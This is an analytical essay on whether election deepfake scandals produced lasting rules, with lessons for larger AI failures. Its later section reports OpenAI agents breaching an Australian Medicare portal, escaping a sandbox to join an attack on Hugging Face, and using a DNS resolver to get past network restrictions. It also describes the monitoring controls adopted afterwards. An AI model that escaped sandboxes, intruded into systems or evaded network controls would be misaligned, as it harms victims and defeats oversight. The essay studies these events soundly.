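Audience size does not explain which incidents were followed by rules. The robocalls went to fewer than 10,000 phones and preceded the quickest binding rule in the table. The Starmer audio had 1.5 million views, but no binding rule followed it. In Hungary, seven videos by one pro-government group drew about 85 million views, and no new rule is known to have followed.

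### Three theories of how events change policy

Political scientists have studied for decades whether shocking events lead to laws. The economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle" in his 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology". Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list its five stages: the pre-problem state, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", realising the costs of significant progress, gradual decline of public interest, and the post-problem state. On this account, people lose interest once they learn what a solution would cost, often before anyone has solved the problem.

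If Downs was right, a rule should come quickly or not at all. Peters and Hogwood found some support for this in US federal organisations, whose activity peaked during the height of public concern or just after it. The FCC ruling and the California laws fit that pattern. India's binding rules came 28 months after the Mandanna video, so they do not fit unless the sexualised images made with Grok restarted the cycle. An Indian official did cite those images when defending the three-hour deadline. Deepfakes of politicians may also be an unusual issue, because the people they target write the laws and have their own reasons to stay interested after public concern fades.

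John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) puts less weight on public mood. It describes three streams that run mostly independently: problems officials notice, proposals specialists have been developing, and politics, such as elections and changes of government. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and advocates have to use it before it closes. An event can open the window, but if nobody has a workable proposal ready, little will change.

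A focusing event is sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and concluded that different kinds of disaster produce different kinds of politics. According to a publisher's summary of his findings, outrage at the visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation. A later review, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, traces the idea of focusing events to Kingdon and adds that such events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

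An election deepfake is a weak focusing event by these standards. It is sudden, but fakes are no longer rare, and their damage isn't visible like oil on an Alaskan beach. Nobody can identify any votes that the Slovak clip changed, for example. Officials usually cite the harm that the next fake might do.

### Counting incidents and lasting rules

The simplest test is to sort jurisdictions by whether a viral fake came before the rule, then by whether the rule lasted. To count as lasting, a rule must also have been used at the next major election. A jurisdiction without a rule counts as a failure once it has held a national election after the clip appeared, excluding any election whose campaign the clip appeared in. Slovakia held a presidential election six months after its clip, and the UK held a general election nine months after the Starmer audio, so both count as failures.

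| | Lasting rule | No lasting rule | Too early to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral incident came first | 0 | 4 (Slovakia, UK, New Hampshire, California) | 4 (India, Indonesia, Ireland, Hungary) |
| No major incident first | 2 (South Korea, Brazil) | 2 (Minnesota, Texas) | 0 |

The New Hampshire case includes the FCC ruling and the state's 2024 law, neither of which has a clear record of use. Minnesota has had a deepfake law since 2023 and Texas since 2019. Both laws are in force, but no fine or conviction under either is publicly known.

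None of the four incidents that can be judged produced a lasting rule, but four cases are too few to conclude that the chance is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so k successes in n cases give an estimated chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2). After an incident, the estimated chance of a lasting rule is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 17%. Without an incident, where two of four cases succeeded, it is (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50%.

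The formula assumes that, before seeing any cases, every chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely. The same assumption gives a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time:

| Group | Successes | Cases | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident first | 0 | 4 | 17% | 1% to 52% |
| No incident first | 2 | 4 | 50% | 15% to 85% |
| Incident first, if all four undecided rules fail | 0 | 8 | 10% | 0% to 34% |
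| Incident first, if all four undecided rules last | 4 | 8 | 50% | 21% to 79% |

The ranges overlap too much for the table to show that incidents make lasting rules less likely. The table does make it doubtful that a viral deepfake will usually be followed by a durable law, as is popularly expected, because there is only about a 3% probability that the "incident first" group's success rate is above one half. The four undecided cases could still change this. India is the most likely to, since officials probably used its three-hour rule in the 2026 state elections.

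The results depend heavily on a few classifications. If the 2022 clip of Yoon Suk Yeol's AI avatar counts as a major incident, South Korea moves to the top row, and the estimates become 29% after an incident and 40% without one. If a rule can count as a success without anybody having used it, New Hampshire becomes a success, and so does California, because its law on labelling political ads is still in force. The estimates then rise to 50% after an incident and 83% without one.

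The way the cases were chosen is a more serious problem. Brazil and South Korea are on the list because their strong rules attract attention, but the bottom row leaves out most countries that had neither a scandal nor a rule. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a global scientific body, looked at AI use in all 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024 and found no recorded incident in a fifth of them, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. Checking whether those ten or so countries have since adopted a rule would be an easy way to fill in the row. Most of them probably have not, in which case the 50% estimate is much too high.

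### Whether incidents only speed up work already under way

Another possibility is that viral deepfakes only speed up procedures that officials have already begun, as the Exxon Valdez spill did with oil-spill bills that Congress had been arguing over for fourteen years. If so, places with work in progress should have acted quickly after an incident, and the others slowly or never.

| Jurisdiction | Work under way when the clip appeared | Time from clip to binding rule |
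|---|---|---|
| United States (FCC) | Inquiry opened 66 days earlier | 18 days |
| California | Bills introduced at least 163 days earlier | 53 days |
| Indonesia | Court petition filed 41 days earlier | 361 days |
| India | None known on synthetic media | 28 months |
| Ireland | Removal powers passed in 2022 but not in force | None known after 13 months |
| Slovakia | None known | None after 38 months |
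| United Kingdom | None (Parliament had just finished the Online Safety Act) | None after almost 38 months |
| Hungary | None known at national level | None known after 13 months |

The pattern mostly holds. The three jurisdictions that adopted a rule within a year all had a procedure open beforehand. India had none and took more than two years, and Slovakia and the UK still have no rule. The UK's timing was unlucky, because Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act in September 2023, a few weeks before the Starmer audio appeared. Meta's policy change in April 2024 also fits, since the company had begun its review the previous spring.

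Viral incidents probably sped up these rules by months at most. The FCC's ruling was already close and no commenter had opposed it, so the robocalls probably brought it forward by weeks or months. In California, the legislature's session ended on 31 August 2024 and the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto bills, so the Harris video made Newsom's signature on 17 September at most 13 days earlier. The video had more effect on the law's content, if Kohls's lawyers are right that legislators removed the exemption for satire because of it. There is no sign that the process sped up in Indonesia, where the Constitutional Court took 13 months to rule on the petition.

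Ireland is harder to explain this way. Its parliament had already given the Electoral Commission the power to order removals, and that power was meant for fakes like the Connolly bulletin. Yet there is no evidence that the government has since brought it into force. The European Commission had raised objections, and a shocking video could not settle the dispute over which level of government has authority.

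The U.S. Federal Election Commission declined to write a deepfake rule in September 2024, after both the robocalls and the Harris video. The FCC's plan for AI disclosures in broadcast ads split its commissioners by party and was never adopted, although all five had voted to propose fining Kramer. An incident seems to help a pending measure that few people oppose, but to do little for one already stuck in a partisan or constitutional fight. The Exxon Valdez spill did break a fourteen-year deadlock over a contested measure, which suggests that a deepfake creates much less pressure for new rules than an oil spill does.

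Kingdon's theory, in which a proposal must be ready and the politics must allow it, explains this better than Downs's theory or the simple idea that scandals cause laws. But the comparison rests on only eight jurisdictions, and "work under way" is a loose category. Someone in almost every parliament had a draft on AI by late 2023, and researchers will look harder for earlier work when they find a rule than when they find none.

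### Legal powers and speech law

Differences in law may explain the results even if the incidents had no effect. Brazil's electoral court could write its own campaign rules, order posts down and fine a platform for each day of delay. South Korea's election commission was already sending platforms tens of thousands of deletion requests. In India, the ministry could amend the rules for platforms without a parliamentary vote. All three could act on a fake as soon as they decided it was illegal.

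Officials in Slovakia, Ireland and the UK could only make requests. Slovakia's regulator contacted five platforms on the day of the clip, and the Irish commission reached Meta within about two hours. Both responded quickly, but neither could issue an order. British police can enforce the criminal law but found that none of it applied.

In the United States, by contrast, legislatures in about 26 states passed rules in less than three years, but courts then blocked several of them because of the First Amendment or Section 230. A viral incident can get a bill signed, but it cannot change how strictly a judge reviews the law. California's laws failed on questions that the judge would have asked about any such ban, with or without Kohls's video.

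The outcomes in the table are better predicted by whether regulators already had the necessary powers and speech law allowed restrictions than by whether there was a scandal. Both conditions held in the two clear successes and in India, whose rule is the most likely of the undecided ones to last. Indonesia shows that a court ruling is not enough without an agency to apply it, because its Constitutional Court defined acceptable candidate pictures but set no penalty. Minnesota's ban is an exception, since it has survived so far even though US courts are hostile to such laws. With a dozen jurisdictions and at least three possible causes, almost any explanation can be made to fit, so this one deserves only moderate confidence.

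A government that can suppress a deepfake within hours can also suppress satire or a genuine leak. Some places have no lasting rule because their courts took that danger seriously, so the absence of a rule does not necessarily mean that the government ignored the problem.

### Whether the harm justified stronger rules

A weak response would be sensible if election deepfakes did little damage, and several counts suggest that the 2024 wave was smaller than people feared. The International Panel on the Information Environment found 215 incidents across the 50 countries, an average of about four per country, with 30 each in India and the United States. Not all of them were disinformation, although CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, describes them that way. CIVICUS itself reports that 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, including outreach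 to voters. The Knight Institute separately reviewed 78 cases and found no intent to deceive in 39. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated in 2024.

The most detailed measurement comes from Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April, using election keywords and, on Reddit, selected forums. They ran every image through a detector they had trained on more than five million pictures, then used a language model to sort the flagged images by apparent purpose.

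The detector flagged 5.9% of images as deepfakes, with rates of 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. The rate was 9.2% for accounts the researchers classed as right-leaning and 3.9% for left-leaning ones. About half of the flagged images were benign or unrelated to politics. On X, where the researchers could count views six months later, all deepfakes received 0.5% of views, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1%.

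Platforms deserve little credit for the deepfakes' limited spread. Within six months, 13.8% of deepfake posts on X had disappeared, compared with 13.0% of other posts. Few people looked at the deepfakes, and most came from accounts with modest followings.

On a test set of 1,057 real and 163 fake images, the detector recognised 99.2% of the real ones and 77.9% of the fakes. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that they undercounted the fakes. The detector flagged 5.9% of the whole collection. If its error rates held there, the true share p would satisfy 0.779p + 0.008(1 − p) = 0.059, which gives about 6.6%, and roughly one in eight flagged images would be genuine. The study also uses "deepfake" for any AI-made image, including simple logo edits, so the share showing a real politician doing something invented must be much lower.

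These results are good evidence that synthetic pictures did not flood Canadian politics. They are much weaker evidence about a clip like the Slovak one, because the study left out audio, messaging apps, Facebook and TikTok. The most important exception is also lost in the study's averages. Realistic fabricated images that imitated news were uncommon but drew more views than most of the openly political kinds. A single convincing recording released two days before a vote would barely change a weekly average.

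Nor was reach small everywhere. The Hungarian videos drew more than ten views for every eligible voter, mostly because an organised campaign paid to promote them. Limited reach is a fair description of what anonymous users achieved in Canada and a poor one of what a governing party and its allies can achieve. (Hungary's governing party lost, which shows that reach and effect are different things.)

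Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that the world prepared for the wrong threat. She finds no documented case in which a deepfake video decided an election in 2024, while other harms grew quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Of 389 papers on detecting specific kinds of deepfake, 71% concerned videos of public figures and one concerned sexual images made by the victim's peers. Raza blames this partly on attention, since a single fake of a head of state leads to worldwide coverage and policy hearings, while the abuse of thousands of private victims leads to an annual report.

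Raza's argument supports moving effort towards intimate images and voice scams, and the US Congress set a takedown deadline for intimate images before it set one for political fakes. The argument is weaker against election rules. Raza restricts the claim to video and names the Slovak audio as the closest counterexample, and the fakes that most alarmed officials in 2023 and 2024 were audio. Nobody can measure how a clip changed votes, so one would expect a lack of documented effects even if some clips had changed votes. The record supports narrow rules, covering the last few days of a campaign or false information about how to vote, better than bans lasting months.

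If governments' responses had worked, the number of incidents might have fallen after them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with methods that epidemiologists use for patchy disease reports. It analysed 296 deepfake incidents of every kind, including fraud, from the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. It adjusted the monthly counts for reporting delays, media interest (measured by Google searches) and the availability of deepfake tools (estimated from the popularity of eight open-source projects).

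The adjusted level jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The researchers analysed self-driving cars in the same way and found that incidents returned to normal within a year of fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018. Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to who controls the technology. A few companies run the cars under government permits and can stop them, but nobody can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have already copied thousands of times.

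The finding of no recovery depends partly on the algorithm's settings. When the researchers let the algorithm split the series more finely, the adjusted level for February to September 2025 fell back close to the long-run average. The raw count was at its highest in that period, about 13 incidents a month, but tool use had grown even faster than the reports. The method also performed poorly where they could check it. Its phases for self-driving cars matched California's compulsory crash reports barely more often than chance.

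They also compared the three months before and after individual policies, 22 in all:

| Event | Date | Change in adjusted risk (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest | December 2019 | +1.77 | Yes |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | No |
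| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | No |

A similar test on the platform labelling policies from around March 2024, the period of the Munich accord, found a small decline of 0.16 that could easily be due to chance. Abraham and colleagues read the results as evidence that rules work when they apply to a company that controls distribution, and fail when they rely on the good behaviour of anonymous users. That is plausible and fits what happened when Brazil's court fined Meta, but the TikTok result is far too weak to support it. In 2020 the database was recording about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so the six months around TikTok's change probably contained only one or two.

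## What the record implies for larger AI failures

Many people who study catastrophic risks from AI expect governments to regulate it seriously only after a warning shot, meaning an AI failure that alarms people without being catastrophic. Election deepfakes are a small test of that idea, and none of the four scandals that can already be judged produced a lasting rule. In two larger failures in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on X, made huge numbers of sexualised images of real people, and OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers.

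### The warning-shot argument

The optimistic case is mainly about politics. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pauses, deployment limits and mandatory oversight look infeasible today and may be open to discussion only after a concrete incident. It adds that strange behaviour in safety tests has already shifted the debate a little.

Sputnik is the usual historical model of a warning shot. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* notes that most Americans knew vaguely about Soviet bombs and missiles but took them seriously only when a satellite passed overhead in 1957. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year. But that law funded faster research, and such a law is much easier to pass than one that restrains a rich industry.

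Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calls the hope for AI warning shots a "fantasy of easy, free support" for people worried about AI in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025). A forum discussion of the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reacting to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern objected that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, so one person may see a warning shot where another sees an easily patched bug. The same discussion quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, complaining that Americans responded to COVID-19 by turning against vaccines. He takes the virus to have been man-made, which is unproven, but his point about the reaction does not depend on that.

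*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that supports an immediate halt to building more capable AI, is the most systematic sceptical analysis. It lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event has to be likely, early enough to leave time for a response, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and react with hostility, not enthusiasm, to further AI development. Somebody also needs to have a policy ready. The essay concludes that an event meeting enough of these conditions may never happen.

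Election deepfakes do not meet several of these conditions. Voters now expect them, nobody can point to the damage, and companies can respond by promising better AI detection. The last condition is close to John Kingdon's point about ready proposals. *When have warning shots led to international agreements*, a review of historical cases, also stresses the importance of ready-made solutions and of governments whose incentives already align.

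Another essay, *Warning shots*, argues that governments could take AI seriously without a disaster. It rejects the usual comparisons with past disasters because politicians could survive most of those, while advanced AI threatens them personally. It argues that governments grasped the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that once politicians understand AI, they should take it as seriously as a possible war. Deepfakes are evidence against this because they target politicians. The UK still has no ban on election deepfakes, even though Keir Starmer, the target of one, became prime minister. But an embarrassing clip is a much smaller threat to politicians than the one the essay describes.

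### Grok's images and the first regulators to act

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The table measures lags from 1 January 2026, a few days after the trend began, so the true lags are slightly longer.

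| Action | Date in 2026 | Days from 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry gives X 72 hours to report on its safeguards | 2 January | 1 |
| xAI, Grok's maker, limits image requests on X to paying subscribers | 9 January | 8 |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 January | 9 |
| Malaysia blocks Grok | 11 January | 10 |
| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens an investigation | 12 January | 11 |
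| California's attorney general opens an investigation | 14 January | 13 |
| X announces that Grok will stop putting real people in revealing clothing | 14 January | 13 |
| European Commission opens proceedings under the DSA | 26 January | 25 |
| India publishes its amended IT Rules | 10 February | 40 |
| EU amendment containing the nudification ban takes effect | 27 July | 207 |
| EU ban applies | 2 December | 335 |

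Several of these officials had done much less about political fakes. Indonesia had no known official response to the Suharto video in 2024, but it blocked Grok entirely in nine days. Ofcom could investigate because the Online Safety Act covers intimate images, though it does not cover elections. X had ignored Labour's requests over the Starmer audio, but it changed its product within two weeks, after two countries had blocked Grok and others had opened investigations. The first change was poor because it left the feature available to anyone who paid.

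The EU ban on AI nudification apps shows how much it matters to have a bill already in progress. The European Commission had proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to delay some of its duties, so a bill was already moving through the legislature when the scandal broke. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament in charge of the bill there, led the push to add the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

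The AI Act now prohibits selling or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

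The wording, read literally, may not cover images of women edited to show them in bikinis, which many Grok users asked for. The Commission's guidelines could settle the question, but they are still in draft. Consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Another duty that began on the same day may matter more for elections. Jarovsky explains that companies whose generative AI was on the EU market before 2 August 2026 now have to mark its output as AI-made in a machine-readable form. The mark would help platforms spot a fake candidate video if its maker used a compliant tool and nobody removed the mark.

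The United States had legislated earlier, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. It was the only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) that December. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made, and gave platforms a year to prepare for the 48-hour removal duty. That duty began in May 2026, four months too late for the Grok images. The act defines an intimate image as one showing nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably would not have covered the bikini pictures either.

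The act grew out of an incident in October 2023, when a classmate made fake nude pictures of girls at a school in Aledo, Texas. Their families campaigned with Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill the following June. Almost nobody in Congress wanted to defend the images, and the House passed the bill 409 to 2. It was signed 19 months after the pictures were made.

### The agents that broke into other people's computers

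At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Somebody at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts.

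| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Its staff confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | About 92 |
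| News of the breach is public | By 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI discovered that its agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal while reviewing billions of past agent runs, then took another 29 days to tell the victim. It emailed a public inbox for security tips, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said in the email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) confirms that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones.

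Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. The Labor government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Information Age describes the breach as strengthening the government's case for the legislation, which suggests the idea predated the breach.

A different attack alarmed Washington. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI found the attack on 20 July and shut it down. It then stopped training for two weeks from late July (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The pause became public on 18 August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out new monitoring and security measures.

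The improvements OpenAI had announced were not enough. Only a month later, on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI blamed "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The incident was much milder than the July attack.

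OpenAI published a fuller set of changes on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of the sandboxes. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Models must pass a safety review before employees use them and another before release. OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

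These measures are serious, and stricter than anything the platforms promised at Munich in 2024, but they are voluntary. OpenAI still decides which incidents to disclose and refers disagreements to an internal safety group, so if something like the Medicare breach happened again, the victim could learn of it just as late.

Officials acted quickly, but binding rules were slow to follow. On 23 July, three days after OpenAI found the Hugging Face attack, members of the House unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, but that bill did not begin as a response to the attack, since a discussion draft had appeared seven weeks earlier (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

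Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, senators from both parties had sent OpenAI questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*). Two of them, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

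At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley summed up his case for liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

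On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued as well. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. The complaint alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026). Bonta is using general laws, as New Hampshire's prosecutors did against Steve Kramer.

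*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares the three major federal proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

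### How the lags compare

| Event | Company's first known action | First official action | New binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election clips, 2023–2026 | Usually hours to five days, where platforms acted at all | Usually hours to three days | 18 days to 28 months, or none |
| Grok images | 8 days | 1 day | 40 days in India; 207 days in the EU, applied after 335 |
| Hugging Face attack (from its discovery) | Same day | 3 days for a bill, 119 for a state lawsuit | None after 137 days |
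| Medicare breach | 83 days to tell the victim | 84 days | None after 168 days |

The Medicare case differs from the others and is probably the most worrying, because nobody in Australia knew about the breach until OpenAI wrote to report it. Deepfakes are public by design, so the person impersonated usually hears about them within hours.

Binding rules took months in all of these cases unless officials already had a draft. India's ministry had drafted its rules before the Grok scandal and added the three-hour and two-hour deadlines within six weeks of it. The scandal probably made the rules stricter, as the Harris video seems to have done in California.

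### Whether election deepfakes are a fair guide

Many of the same companies and officials respond to both election deepfakes and larger AI failures. X and OpenAI signed the Munich accord, and Congress, the European Commission and India's IT ministry have dealt with both problems. Bonta, who sued OpenAI, is also defending California's deepfake laws. In both cases, companies announce safeguards soon after an embarrassment, and outsiders then have to trust them to keep the safeguards running, which they don't always do. Meta, for example, dropped its American fact-checkers.

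However, there are good reasons to expect a stronger response to a larger failure. The harm from election deepfakes is disputed, and restricting them raises free speech objections, which led American judges to strike down laws in California and Hawaii. Hacking a government website is not protected speech, and OpenAI does not deny that its agents did it. Deepfake makers are also often anonymous, while a few companies run the most capable agents and can switch them off. In that respect, agents are more like the self-driving cars that Abraham and colleagues studied than like deepfake software. The comparison will weaken as people download capable open-weight models and run them on their own machines.

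Other differences suggest that the response to larger AI failures would be weaker. Restricting frontier AI would cost some of the world's richest companies far more than a labelling rule costs a platform. Senators may also fear that restrictions would help China win the AI race, a concern that doesn't apply to fake campaign videos. Some larger failures would also be harder to trace than a deepfake. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a pandemic that somebody started with AI's help. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and the only evidence of AI's role might be chat logs that the AI company had deleted or preferred not to reveal. The public might then want more AI, to design vaccines, rather than less.

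Visible disruption matters more than technical seriousness. The same essay contrasts the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, with the 2015 hack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians. The first did no physical damage but caused queues at petrol stations and drew in the White House, while the second caused an outage that lasted hours and is little remembered outside the security field. By that standard the Medicare breach was a weak warning shot, because nobody's benefits stopped and no patient records are known to have leaked.

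Gwern's objection also fits the agent incidents well. OpenAI described the September escape as a gap in its network controls, as one would describe a patchable bug, and Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related complaint that when a model misbehaves, AI companies retrain it until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. OpenAI has since moved some way from this. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, with guidelines for investigating incidents.

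On balance, election deepfakes are a fair guide to the order and rough speed of responses to larger AI failures, but we can infer little from them about how far governments would go after an undeniable disaster.

### Cautious forecasts

We can use these lags to estimate the chance that Congress will pass binding safety rules for frontier AI by 20 July 2027, a year after OpenAI found the Hugging Face attack. Of the governments and regulators that already had a measure under way when an incident happened, the FCC, California and Indonesia adopted a rule within a year, and Ireland did not. The EU and India also did so after Grok, which makes five successes in six cases. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a chance of (5 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 75%.

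That is too optimistic for Congress, because most of those measures faced little organised opposition when officials adopted them. Three contested measures stalled after an incident: the FCC's plan for disclosures in political ads, the petition for a deepfake rule at the Federal Election Commission, and Ireland's removal powers. No successes in three cases gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. The frontier bills have sponsors in both parties, but they face rich opponents and the argument about China. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will also lapse and have to be reintroduced. An estimate of 25% seems reasonable.

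The other estimates below rest on fewer cases and more judgement.

| Forecast | Estimate | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes binding safety rules for frontier AI by 20 July 2027 | 25% | Up if leaders schedule a floor vote; down if the parties split over state laws |
| Australia passes an AI safety law by the end of 2027 | 45% | Up if the government publishes a bill by mid-2027 |
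| An authority penalises someone under the EU nudification ban by the end of 2027 | 35% | Up if the final guidelines cover images like Grok's |
| OpenAI's main November safeguards are all still in place in November 2027 | 55% | Up if a court or law requires them; down if a rival gains by having looser ones |
| After an AI failure that kills people or stops an essential service for days, a binding US rule follows within 18 months | 50% | Up if AI's role is undisputed and a bill is ready |

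The Australian estimate is below 50% because ministers' timetables slip, as India's did with its deepfake rules. The estimate for the EU ban reflects the fact that there has been no known penalty under the Digital Services Act over the Irish and Hungarian fakes. Nudification apps are an easier target because the victims are identifiable and the app itself is illegal.

The estimate for OpenAI's safeguards would have been higher if the platforms had kept more of the promises they made after 2023. OpenAI has a stronger reason to keep its measures than the platforms did, because Bonta is asking a court to order safeguards and his case would be helped if OpenAI weakened its own.

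The last forecast is the most uncertain. The Exxon Valdez spill led to a federal oil-pollution law after 17 months, while COVID-19 did far more damage and produced surprisingly little lasting preparation for the next pandemic. The forecast also counts any binding rule, including one that mostly funds AI for defence. Such a law might be the easiest to pass after a serious cyberattack, as funding was after Sputnik, but it would do little to stop AI companies from causing the next failure.
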